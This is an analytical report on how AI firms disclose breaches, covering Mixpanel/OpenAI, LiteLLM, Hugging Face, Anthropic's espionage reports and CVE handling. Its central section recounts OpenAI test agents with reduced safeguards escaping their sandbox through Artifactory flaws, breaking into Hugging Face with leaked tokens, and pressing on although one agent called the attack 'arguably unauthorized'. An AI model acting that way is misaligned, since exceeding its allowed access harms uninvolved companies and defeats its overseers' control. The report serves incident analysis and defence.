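OpenAI wrote that Mixpanel became aware of the attacker on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November. OpenAI published its notice the next day, 17 days after Mixpanel's discovery. Mixpanel had told OpenAI earlier that it was investigating, but OpenAI did not say when. Counting from either 9 or 25 November alone would be misleading, because a company often can't warn its customers until its supplier tells it whose data the attacker took.

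Users could act on this notice more easily than on the Spaces notice. OpenAI listed the kinds of data the attacker might have taken, and ruled out passwords, keys, payment details and conversations. It warned of phishing, in which criminals use personal details to make a fraudulent message look genuine, and said users did not need to change their passwords or keys.

OpenAI did not disclose how many people were affected, who the attacker was or how the attacker got in. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025) reported that Mixpanel had detected the attack on 8 November, a day earlier than OpenAI said, and had traced it to a phishing message sent by SMS.

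On 19 December, OpenAI corrected its account of who was affected. The original notice mentioned only API users, but the data also covered a limited number of ChatGPT users who had contacted the help centre or logged in to the developer site. OpenAI said it had already notified them along with everyone else. It put the dated correction at the top of the notice.

### The LiteLLM attack of March 2026

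LiteLLM is a Python package that developers use to connect their programs to different companies' language models. On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions to the Python Package Index (PyPI), where developers download Python software. These versions searched the user's machine for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to the attacker.

The first public warnings came from outside the LiteLLM project. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company reported the attack to PyPI and posted updates during the day. At 13:03 UTC it noted that someone using the owner's account had closed the public discussion on GitHub, while hundreds of automated accounts flooded it with spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attacker had very likely taken over the LiteLLM author's accounts, in which case users could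 not rely on the project's own channels for a warning.

By the next day LiteLLM had published a notice, which it kept updating. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) names the two bad versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, and explains how to check for them. It lists a suspicious file and two internet addresses as indicators of compromise. LiteLLM added the second address on 26 March, so anyone who had searched their logs the day before had to search again. LiteLLM told users of the bad versions to replace every credential on the affected machines, and listed the safe installation routes.

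LiteLLM also published checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents, for earlier releases it had examined, so that users could check their own copies against them. In a later update, LiteLLM (2026) reported that the security firm Veria Labs had independently reviewed the last 20 versions and that they showed no sign of tampering.

LiteLLM believed that the attack had begun with Trivy, a security scanner it used when preparing releases. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 2 April, also states that a compromised copy of Trivy had exposed a token for uploading packages. LiteLLM did not name an attacker. Datadog Security Labs attributed the attack to a campaign called TeamPCP, which had already reached Trivy and several other software projects, so users could see which other tools they needed to check.

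LiteLLM and PyPI disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM wrote that it was about 40 minutes, from 10:39 UTC until PyPI quarantined them. PyPI put the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours and 32 minutes. If PyPI counted from 10:39, the first report of malware arrived shortly before noon, after LiteLLM's 40 minutes had ended, and the quarantine began at about 13:11.

A company that relied on the shorter figure might have wrongly cleared a program it had built at noon. LiteLLM's detailed advice was safer, because it told everyone who had installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check. But the notice also included scanning scripts from volunteers, which by default covered only 08:00 to 12:44. By PyPI's timeline, the default settings would have missed installations in the last 27 minutes before the quarantine.

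PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, or about 780 a minute. Developers and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. From these figures, PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of installations fetched whatever version was newest. The count is a poor measure of the number of victims, since one company's automated systems can download a package many times a day.

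Neither LiteLLM nor PyPI gave a CVE number for the attack. The CVE rules allow one for a tampered product but do not require it. Schaumann's *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026), sent to a security mailing list on 25 March, gave other public identifiers for the attack. One of them leads to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), a machine-readable record that lists both bad versions, so a scanner that used OSV could find them without a CVE number.

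### The five cases compared

The table gives the time from detection to public notice because operators seldom publish the date an intruder first got in. A company can detect an intrusion months after it began and disclose it within days.

| Case | Detection to public notice | Entry point | CVE number | Indicators of compromise | Attribution | Later updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | No notice; press report about 15 months after staff heard | Not published | None | None | Private individual, according to anonymous sources | None by the time of the press reports |
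| Hugging Face flaws, April 2024 | Not published | Uploaded model; building of a Space | None given | None; a researchers' test | Wiz's own researchers | None known |
| Hugging Face Spaces, May 2024 | At most about 4 days | Not published | None given | None | None | No fuller account known |
| Mixpanel and OpenAI, November 2025 | 17 days after Mixpanel's discovery; 1 day after OpenAI got the data | SMS phishing, according to the press | None | None | None | Correction on 19 December |
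| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Outside warning the same day; project's notice by the next day | Upload token exposed through Trivy | None given; PYSEC-2026-2 instead | One file and two internet addresses | TeamPCP, according to outside researchers | Several in the first week; PyPI's report after 9 days |

The blanks in the CVE column have different causes. The Mixpanel attackers tricked someone with a text message, so there may have been no product flaw to number. Hugging Face did not publish how the intruder got into Spaces, so nobody outside the company can tell whether there was a flaw in that case.

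### Why registries and outside researchers publish more

Much of the evidence about a malicious package is public, because anyone with a copy can analyze it and publish the addresses it contacts. The evidence of an intrusion into a hosted platform is mostly in the operator's private logs, so if the operator publishes little, outsiders can't recover the missing details.

Users of a package also have to clean up their own machines, which they can't do without version numbers and file names. The operator of a hosted service can do much of the cleanup itself, as Hugging Face did when it cancelled tokens, so it may see less need to explain the breach. That reason is weak when users have stored keys to other services, because the operator can't cancel those keys.

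PyPI risked less by disclosing details than a breached company would. The attacker had uploaded the LiteLLM packages with a valid token stolen elsewhere, so PyPI could publish its own response times without admitting a break-in. A non-profit foundation supports PyPI, which has an interest in teaching developers safer habits, and such advice took up much of its report. PyPI had also published an analysis on its blog about a week after an earlier attack on Ultralytics, another AI package. A break-in at PyPI's own servers would be a fairer comparison with Hugging Face.

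Wiz, like other outside researchers, could describe each step because its own staff had taken it, whereas a breached operator has to reconstruct an intruder's actions from logs that may be incomplete. Researchers also usually publish after the flaw has been fixed, and detailed findings bring them recognition and customers. An operator has to consider lawsuits, police requests and the chance that the intruder still has access.

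In an advisory on Gradio, a library for building web applications around AI models, GitHub Security Lab gave each problem its own identifier and listed the secrets it could expose. The researchers wrote that they were unsure whether an attacker could use one of the problems to run code, and explained why they had reported it anyway.

LiteLLM shows that the victim of a breach can also publish a lot of information quickly. Its notice was more useful than PyPI's report to users who had to check their machines that week. PyPI's report was useful too, because it corrected the account of how long the danger had lasted, which PyPI was better placed to measure.

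### What a survey of 264 AI vendors adds

These five cases were chosen for contrast, so they cannot show how often AI companies conceal breaches, and they do not show that disclosure improved between 2024 and 2026. The LiteLLM notice is more detailed than the Spaces notice, but it concerns a downloadable package, which may explain the difference better than the date does. The cases also include only breaches that became public. The forum intrusion became public only because people inside OpenAI talked to a reporter, and there is no way to count the breaches that nobody talked about.

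A larger study, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025), covers the related question of how AI companies receive reports of flaws from outsiders. Piao, Woods and Li selected 264 companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for each company's reporting policy on its website, on platforms that pay for reports of flaws, and in the standard file that websites use to publish security contacts.

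The study found no reporting channel at 96 companies, or 36% of its sample. About a quarter of these published a general statement on security. Another 40% of the sample paid for valid reports, and about 16% accepted reports under a published policy without paying. The rest offered little more than a contact address. Only 8% of AI model makers lacked a channel, compared with 68% of companies that sold data science and machine-learning platforms.

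Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI-specific problems in their policies. The researchers divided these policies into 422 passages and sorted the passages by content. To test the method, two of them separately sorted the same 100 passages and agreed closely (a score of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement). Companies almost always accepted reports about access to other customers' data, the kind of weakness that Wiz found. But only 3 of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules, treated them as valid reports.

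Of the policies that mentioned AI, 65% included a commitment on response times, compared with 31% of the others. Without one, a researcher who has found a way into a platform may not know how long to wait before warning its users.

Piao and colleagues acknowledge that their sample favours established companies and that they could not see invitation-only schemes. They also note that a policy may cover AI flaws under its general terms without mentioning AI. The study does not examine what companies tell customers after a break-in, which can differ widely from their policies on reporting flaws. Piao and colleagues placed Hugging Face among the nine companies that most actively encouraged reports of AI flaws, although its Spaces notice had left out how the intruder got in and how long they had access.

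## The Hugging Face notice of July 2026 and how the attacker was identified

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents must find and exploit weaknesses in software, and reduced the safeguards that normally make its models refuse such work. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but on 8 July some of them reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own machines to store software packages.

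The agents then searched Hugging Face for solutions to their test tasks. They found some Hugging Face users' access tokens, which were publicly available online. Between 11 and 13 July they used these tokens and flaws in Hugging Face's software to break into parts of the production systems that run its live service. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets, collected internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

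Hugging Face published its first notice on Thursday 16 July, three days after the attacker's last action that investigators later recovered. The notice did not name an attacker. OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were responsible. The two companies worked this out on 20 July, when they compared their findings.

### What Hugging Face confirmed on 16 July

Hugging Face confirmed that an intruder had accessed "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials that its own services used. It also explained how the intrusion began, which it had not done after the Spaces breach in 2024. The intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the programs that process uploads, which allowed them to run code on a worker. The intruder then took control of the underlying machine, collected more credentials and moved into several internal clusters (groups of machines that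 work together).

Hugging Face had already closed both ways in, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. It had also started to replace other credentials as a precaution and reported the intrusion to the police. Other companies that process uploaded datasets could use this part of the notice to decide where to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems.

Secure Blink, a security company, thought the biggest gap in the notice was the exact type of credential the intruder had taken. Hugging Face had mentioned "cloud and cluster credentials", but not whether they were long-lived keys or temporary ones that expire automatically. A business partner whose systems accept Hugging Face's credentials would want to know this. The lack of dates mattered more to most people who only download models from the Hub.

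### "No evidence" and "verified clean"

Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces. It gave a different assurance about its published software packages and container images (packaged programs ready to run), which it had "verified clean".

The reliability of Hugging Face's finding of no evidence depends on how thoroughly it searched, but it did not explain which logs its staff had searched or how far back the logs went. "Verified" suggests a more positive check, such as comparing each file with a known good copy, but Hugging Face did not describe that method either. Since Git records every change to a model, the company could have told users whether it had looked for unexpected commits made during the intrusion, which would have made its assurance about public models much easier to trust.

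Hugging Face's assurance about software also covered only container images and published packages, not source code. OpenAI later reported that on 13 July the agents had changed one of Hugging Face's private source repositories and started its automatic build process. Nobody merged or released the change, so the published packages could still be clean. But someone who read only the notice would not have known that the intruder had changed a source repository.

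On 27 July, Hugging Face published a fuller account, which Schneier quotes at length. The intruder had accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related test. It had also read some operational records of searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models, datasets or Spaces, which largely supports the first notice on this point. However, OpenAI's report describes agents storing copied private data in a public dataset repository on the Hub. If that repository belonged to an uninvolved user, its owner might well call this tampering.

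In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach recommends separating what the models did, what the surrounding system permitted and what Hugging Face confirmed. This separation also helps when reading the first notice. An intruder who controlled several clusters could have done a great deal of damage, and Hugging Face had found signs of only a small part of it. That was somewhat reassuring for users, but it did not prove that nothing else had happened.

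### What was still open, and what users could do

Hugging Face was still checking whether the intruder had reached any partner or customer data when it published the notice. It promised to contact affected parties directly, although it had no address for people who had downloaded public models without an account. Four days later, it was still investigating, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The answer became public on 27 July, eleven days after the notice.

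Hugging Face advised all users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. As after the Spaces breach, users did not know exactly which period to review. The only timing details in the notice were that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion "earlier this week" and that the intruder had moved through its clusters "over a weekend".

A careful reader would probably have searched only Saturday 11 and Sunday 12 July, and would have missed the final 14 hours, because the last recovered action took place at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face later dated the first recovered action to 02:28 UTC on 9 July, but the earlier activity includes the agents' preparations on other companies' machines. OpenAI dates the first leak of files from Hugging Face's workers to 11 July. For most users the exposure window was therefore about two and a half days, rather than the four and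 a half days between the first and last recovered actions.

The notice also did not mention that the intruder had used the tokens of ordinary Hugging Face users, perhaps because the company had not discovered this. OpenAI later reported that on 10 July an agent had found 14 of these tokens in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could change content on the Hub. The tokens' owners had far more reason than other users to check their accounts, but the public advice was the same for everyone.

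Hugging Face also did not give CVE numbers for the flaws, which became a separate story in the following weeks. It described how its AI tools had extracted indicators of compromise from a log of more than 17,000 events, but did not publish any of the indicators.

Almost half of the notice is about using AI to defend against AI. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the attack commands it submitted. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines. This information was valuable to other security teams but less helpful to users who wanted to know which downloads to check. The notice omits the dates of the intrusion, which would have taken one line.

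### Five layers of attribution

The question "who attacked Hugging Face?" covers several separate questions, and investigators need different evidence for each. They may know which machines an intruder used long before they know who controlled them. Attacks involving AI agents also raise a new question about which model chose the actions.

| Layer | Question | Hugging Face on 16 July | What the two companies established later |
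|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Which machines, accounts and services did the intruder use? | Many short-lived sandboxes and some public services, none of them named | A test application on the cloud service Modal, an account at an unnamed storage service, and OpenAI's Artifactory server |
| Tooling | What kind of software carried out the attack? | A framework for AI agents, apparently built on a security research tool | OpenAI's own cyber-capability tests |
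| Model | Which language model chose the actions? | Not known | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI research model |
| Operator | Who was running the model? | Not known | OpenAI, whose staff had not ordered the attack |
| Intent | What was the attack for? | Not stated | Finding solutions to the test tasks |

Investigators who go by infrastructure can easily blame the wrong party, because intruders often work from machines and accounts that belong to other victims. The agents attacked Hugging Face from an application that a Modal customer had left open to the internet, and they logged in as users whose tokens had leaked. An investigator who relied on this evidence alone might have accused the customer or the token owners. Modal confirmed that nobody had compromised its platform.

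Hugging Face's guess about the tooling was close, since the agents did come from a security test. But tools rarely identify an operator, because many groups can use the same ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concludes that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack either, partly because anyone can now download frameworks that automate most of the work. It describes campaigns against many victims by a lone activist, by criminals and by a state spy service.

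The models behind the attack belonged to a developer that had deliberately reduced their safeguards for its own test. Hugging Face had considered whether the attacker bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without restrictions, but neither was the case.

The company was right to present these as possibilities and not as a finding. When Axios covered the breach on 20 July, it also reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. A premature claim that such a model had attacked the largest public store of open models would have been false and could have affected that decision.

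Even correctly identifying the model would not have shown who was operating it, because many people can use the same model. In this case the developer and the operator were the same company. When spies or criminals use a commercial model, the developer may see their accounts and working hours, while the victims see what happened on their own machines, so a full account requires information from both.

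Intent is usually the hardest part of attribution, since investigators have to infer it from what an intruder took and what happened to it afterwards. OpenAI had unusual evidence in the text that the models produced while they worked. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) quotes a passage in which an agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then added that the goal was a solution. OpenAI concluded that no human had directed the agents' dangerous actions.

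Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI, according to *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). His judgement is about the company and leaves open how to describe the purpose of software that pursued its task by means nobody had asked for. The usual labels for attackers, spy, criminal and activist, do not fit.

### How OpenAI recognised its own models

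On 17 July, the day after the notice, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this enquiry under 16 July in a summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, but OpenAI's more detailed technical report gives 17 July.

OpenAI's staff had therefore learned of the intrusion almost at once, but the notice contained no address, account name or file hash they could look for in their own logs. The closest thing to a hint was the remark about a security research tool, which could have applied to many organisations.

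On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but saw no link with Hugging Face. The alert came from a separate series of attacks by agents on OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says these attacks did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI's investigators discovered the connection when they followed the agents' traces to an account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". The agents had used the account to store attack files and stolen material. On 20 July the investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had saved from the account, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials.

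Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of these credentials while responding to the intrusion. Its own investigators had also found the hostname (the machine's name on a network) of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same account at Organization 1.

Any one of these matches could have had another explanation. Two unconnected thieves can obtain the same credentials, especially if those credentials are publicly accessible. An outsider could also have taken over OpenAI's server and attacked Hugging Face from there, which would have made OpenAI a victim. Three matches together were very unlikely to be a coincidence, and the evidence was stronger because each company had collected its share before knowing what the other had. OpenAI could then examine its own records of the tests.

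On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", had driven the incident. The public learned the operator's name five days after the notice and eight days after the last recovered action.

OpenAI later corrected its description of the second model, which it had called "pre-release". In an update on 28 July, it said the model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release, and that no model planned for release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. The correction mattered to anyone deciding whether to use OpenAI's next product, because "pre-release" had suggested that the model was planned for release. On 26 August, OpenAI added that the prototype had done most of the work and was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part.

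The announcement of 21 July also credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally. This is true of the attacks on OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face had detected the break-in on its side about a week earlier, and OpenAI made the connection only with the help of Hugging Face's findings.

### Which of the matching details could have been public

Identifying the attacker earlier might have prevented some harm. After 13 July the agents kept attacking OpenAI's internal networks, and on 19 July they gained full administrator access to a research cluster. If OpenAI's staff had recognised their server in a notice on 16 July, they could have stopped the tests before that happened. But neither company has disclosed when Hugging Face first noticed the hostname, so Hugging Face may not have known it by 16 July.

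Hugging Face would also have had a good reason not to publish the hostname, because readers would have taken it as an accusation against OpenAI when OpenAI might have been another victim. A private message would have carried less risk, and Hugging Face could naturally have sent one in reply to OpenAI's enquiry of 17 July. If Hugging Face already had the hostname by then, the two companies could have solved the case three days earlier.

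The account at Organization 1 was even less suitable to name in a public notice. It belonged to a user of that service whose credential had leaked, and outsiders could still reach files the agents had left there. Publishing the account's name would have shown criminals where to find the files. When OpenAI discovered the files, it preserved and removed them, which eliminated much of the danger. It still did not name the service in its August report.

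Hugging Face could have published hashes of the stolen credentials once it had revoked them. A hash of a long random token does not reveal the token, but anyone who finds a copy of the token can calculate its hash and check for a match. A security team at another company that found the stolen files could then have connected them to the breach without having to ask Hugging Face.

Even on 16 July, Hugging Face could have published some details with very little risk. It could have given approximate start and end times for the intrusion, with a warning that they might change, and listed the names of the malicious datasets and the hashes of their files. It had closed the weaknesses on its own servers by then, and a hash does not show anyone how an attack works. Operators of other platforms could then have checked whether they had received the same files.

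Network addresses would have been less useful here than in many intrusions, because the agents worked from short-lived sandboxes and passed instructions through public services that many innocent people use. A company that searched its logs for those addresses might have found hundreds of harmless visits. This is a fair reason to leave out the addresses, but not to leave out every other indicator.

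### Why companies withhold a name

Uncertainty is the most common reason for not naming an attacker, and often the best one. A company that has just stopped an intrusion may have only a list of machines and a vague idea of the tools used, as Hugging Face did. SC Media called attribution notoriously difficult and said it requires extensive analysis. Publishing a guess early also makes it harder to correct later, because journalists and officials will repeat it.

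Intruders can plant false clues. Hugging Face's investigators had to separate the real damage in July from what they called decoy activity. A skilled group can also copy another group's tools or work during another country's office hours. Such imitation becomes easier as investigators publish the clues they rely on more widely.

A company that names an attacker may be sued if it is wrong, and may interfere with a police investigation if it names the attacker too soon. The named party may face criminal charges. After OpenAI came forward, Schneier asked why nobody was charging it under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the case with the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped from a laboratory.

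Attributing a breach can have diplomatic consequences when the suspect may have links to a government. Schneier asked readers to imagine the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model, and predicted that it would cause an international crisis. For several days in July, nobody outside OpenAI could rule out a Chinese model. If Hugging Face had speculated about a foreign state, it might have caused a dispute over what turned out to be an American company's test.

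Finally, investigators may need to keep secret how they identified an intruder. If they reveal which mistake gave the intruder away, the intruder can avoid it next time. Investigators may also need to protect information that another victim or an intelligence service shared in confidence.

Most of these reasons for withholding an attacker's name do not apply to indicators of compromise. A user can check whether an intruder reached their machine by searching for a file hash, without knowing who made the file. LiteLLM's notice of March 2026, for example, listed indicators without naming an attacker.

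A more serious objection to publishing indicators is that attackers read them too. Anthropic described a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. Within hours, published indicators may no longer help block such a group. They remain useful for finding past intrusions, because the group cannot change the traces it has already left in other people's logs.

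Knowing the operator can still be important, as it was in the July intrusion. Once OpenAI had recognised its models, it stopped the tests, shut down the research model and found further accounts that the agents had used, none of which Hugging Face could have done. OpenAI and Hugging Face needed the operator's name for these tasks, but downstream users had the same tokens to replace on 22 July as on 16 July.

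### Anthropic's report of November 2025

Eight months before the intrusion, Anthropic had done almost the opposite, naming an attacker but publishing no indicators. Its summary dated 13 November, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributed a spying campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence". The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations and broken into a handful of them.

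In the full report, Anthropic labeled the group GTG-1002 and stated its connection to China as fact, without giving a confidence level or describing the evidence. SC Media pointed out that Anthropic had not explained its method and that no government agency had publicly confirmed the finding, but added that this did not make the attribution wrong.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described some of the evidence in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He mentioned similarities with the machines and behaviour of earlier Chinese state-backed groups, and a choice of targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to be inactive on a Chinese holiday. Klein said other evidence could not be made public.

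Activity during Chinese office hours is the weaker evidence, because it is easy to imitate and several countries share China's time zone. An overlap with machines from earlier attacks is better evidence, but only if the earlier attributions were right. Outsiders could not check the overlap because Anthropic had not published the addresses. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they had access to private ones, and suggested that they might have wanted people to notice.

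The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the report for containing no indicators of compromise and describing only ready-made techniques that existing products could already detect. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," Beaumont wrote. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted more detail, such as the prompts, code samples and failures, so that defenders could learn from them.

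Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but had not wanted to release them publicly. Anthropic had also notified affected organisations. Private sharing protects an investigation and can reach large companies quickly, but it leaves out small firms and research groups that have no such agreement. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so there may also have been victims it did not know about and could not warn.

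Without technical details, outsiders also found it harder to check Anthropic's other claims. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary, which had said the attack ran at "thousands of requests per second". The correct figure was thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. Anthropic had used the original figure to show that software, not people, had done most of the work.

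By September 2026 Anthropic was publishing more detail. Its report on the Russian espionage group names the malware the group used and has a section headed "Indicators of compromise". Anthropic also gave some of its reasons for the attribution, including one operator's language and alias, the choice of targets and consistency with public reporting on a known group, Midnight Blizzard. In a separate criminal case, it published a web domain the suspects had registered, so companies without a private agreement could search their own logs for it.

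## How the exploited flaws were named, July to September 2026

The OpenAI agents left their test environment through flaws in Artifactory, which many other companies also run on their own machines. JFrog says more than 7,500 developer teams use the product, according to an article by Dan Goodin on Fast Feed. Those companies could have the same flaws on their servers, so they needed to know which ones the agents had exploited and which version would fix them.

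JFrog released a fix on 27 July 2026 and published more than 40 CVE records within about a month. Yet OpenAI's technical report gives a CVE number for only one of the exploited Artifactory flaws, and the agents did not use that flaw to reach Hugging Face. The flaws on Hugging Face's own servers appear to have no CVE numbers.

### What an Artifactory customer could learn, and when

Suppose a company runs Artifactory on its own server, as OpenAI did. The table shows what it could have learned from public sources.

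| Date in 2026 | What became public | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Nothing; OpenAI privately reported one flaw to JFrog | Nothing |
| 21 July | Agents had exploited a zero-day in an unnamed package proxy | Guess whether it ran the same product |
| 27 July | JFrog named Artifactory, released version 7.161.15 and published 13 CVE records | Upgrade, without knowing which flaws the agents had exploited |
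| 12 August | 25 more CVE records, including CVE-2026-66384 | Upgrade again |
| 26 August | Agents had exploited CVE-2026-66384 from 9 July | Treat that flaw as urgent and look for past misuse |
| 27 August | CISA added CVE-2026-66384 to the KEV catalogue | Follow the deadline for US agencies, 10 September |
| 28 August | JFrog published CVE-2026-82329, with a score of 9.8 | Upgrade at once |
| 2 September | CISA added CVE-2026-82329 to the KEV catalogue | Check for intruders if it had not yet upgraded |

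On 21 July, OpenAI described the exploited software only as a third-party "proxy and cache for package registries". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* pointed out that OpenAI had named neither the vendor nor the bug. OpenAI had a good reason to withhold both, because JFrog, the vendor, had not finished the patch. A cautious company could still have restricted its package proxy's internet connections, whichever product it used.

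JFrog identified the product on Monday 27 July, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first named it the next day. JFrog announced in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) that it had already protected its cloud customers and had told those with their own servers to upgrade. It confirmed that OpenAI's models had used previously unknown flaws, but did not say which of the new CVE records described them. Goodin found no mention of exploitation in the release notes, and a JFrog representative declined his request for details.

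The records were brief. NVD's *CVE-2026-66014 Detail* (2026) describes one flaw in a single sentence, as an authentication weakness that "under specific conditions" may let an attacker gain wider rights. It doesn't specify the conditions. NCSC-NL, the Dutch national cyber security centre, grouped the flaws by kind in its own advisory, which gave administrators a slightly better idea of the danger.

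Anyone who read JFrog's blog post had reason to upgrade quickly, but many security teams work from databases that copy CVE records and add automatic estimates of risk. On 4 August, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65616* (2026), an entry in one such database, put the chance of exploitation below 1% and reported that no fix was available, although JFrog listed version 7.146.27 as fixed. The flaw closely resembles one that OpenAI's agents had exploited in June.

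Companies that upgraded to version 7.161.15 on 27 July were also still vulnerable to CVE-2026-66384, which the agents had been exploiting since 9 July. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026), a copy of the public record, lists 7.161.16 as the first safe version in that series. JFrog had reserved the CVE number on 25 July, two days before it released 7.161.15, so it may have known about the flaw by then, although a CNA can also reserve numbers in advance.

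### Eight flaws, nine or thirteen

Published counts of the flaws differ because people counted different things. Thirteen of JFrog's CVE records are dated 27 July. Nine of them affect 7.161 releases before 7.161.15, matching the nine Goodin counted in the release notes for 7.161.15. The other four affect only older series. Willison (2026) counted eight CVE numbers credited to OpenAI in the same notes, so the ninth flaw was probably found by someone else or listed without a credit.

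The OECD's AI-generated summary, *AI Models Discover Critical Software Vulnerabilities, Raising Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), then described all nine as zero-days that OpenAI's models had identified. Readers could easily conclude that the agents had used nine flaws to escape.

Some of the flaws credited to OpenAI may never have been used in an attack. In its update of 28 July, OpenAI said it had reported the zero-day behind the escape "along with other Artifactory vulnerabilities" that its models had identified during the company's review. Goodin traced three of the nine flaws to Khai Tran, a researcher at OpenAI, and thought the agents had probably used at least two of them, but could not confirm it.

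OpenAI's August report describes at least four Artifactory flaws that agents exploited between June and July. Customers therefore had fewer than eight or nine flaws to prioritize, but they could not tell from the records which ones these were. JFrog could have solved this by adding a sentence to the record of each exploited flaw stating that it had been exploited.

JFrog may have thought the usual phrase, "exploited in the wild", did not fit, because the agents had attacked Artifactory on OpenAI's own machines during a test and nobody had reported attacks on other customers. But the test got out of control and harmed another company, so the flaws were usable in a real attack.

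### CVE-2026-66384 took 49 days to reach the KEV catalogue

CVE-2026-66384 is a path traversal flaw that lets a user write data outside the permitted location. OpenAI reported that from 9 July an agent used it to replace a trusted program image in OpenAI's Artifactory cache with one the agents controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the replacement.

JFrog published the record on 12 August, 34 days after the first known use. It credited Kostya Kortchinsky of OpenAI with finding the flaw but did not mention that agents had exploited it. The flaw scored 5.3 out of 10, which is medium severity. JFrog published 25 records that day and rated seven of them high, so a team that worked in order of severity would have dealt with those seven first.

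The CVSS score reflects that an attacker needs an account, the attack is difficult and it exposes no data. The effect on integrity, meaning whether stored data can be trusted, is rated high. This is the most worrying effect for customers, because their own programs may include whatever Artifactory supplies. Artifactory also supports repositories of Hugging Face files, so a company could receive tampered components without a breach at Hugging Face.

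On 26 August, OpenAI's technical report linked CVE-2026-66384 to the incident. The next day, according to Knox Systems' *CVE-2026-66384*, CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue and gave civilian federal agencies until 10 September to fix it. The same update included CVE-2026-53362, according to Paganini's *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws* (2026). OpenAI's agents had exploited this Linux flaw on 19 July. Both numbers appear in OpenAI's report, so CISA probably acted on the report.

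The KEV listing came 49 days after the first known use of the flaw. For the first 34 days there was no public record, and for the next 14 there was a record that did not mention exploitation. CISA listed the flaw one day after OpenAI published the connection. OpenAI or JFrog could have shortened the delay by stating on 12 August that agents had used the flaw, but faster action by CISA would have made little difference.

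Even after the KEV catalogue listed the flaw, some data remained inconsistent. SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-66384* shows it as confirmed exploited because of that listing, but the same page includes a separate CISA assessment that still gives its exploitation status as "none". A company whose software reads only that assessment could have postponed fixing the flaw.

In press coverage, The Stack mistakenly called CVE-2026-66384 a critical flaw that the agents had used to escape their sandbox. The flaw was of medium severity, and OpenAI lists the agents' use of it among attacks on OpenAI's own systems that were "not part of" the events leading to Hugging Face. The error is understandable, since this was the only Artifactory flaw that OpenAI had identified by CVE number.

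### CVE-2026-82329 took five days

JFrog handled its next serious flaw very differently, reserving and publishing CVE-2026-82329 within about four hours on 28 August. The time stamps appear in *Potential authentication bypass leading to administrative access in Artifactory* (2026) from MITRE, which maintains the CVE records. The flaw let an attacker without an account gain administrator rights on a server with default settings. JFrog released fixed versions for six series of Artifactory and described a temporary protection for customers who could not upgrade quickly.

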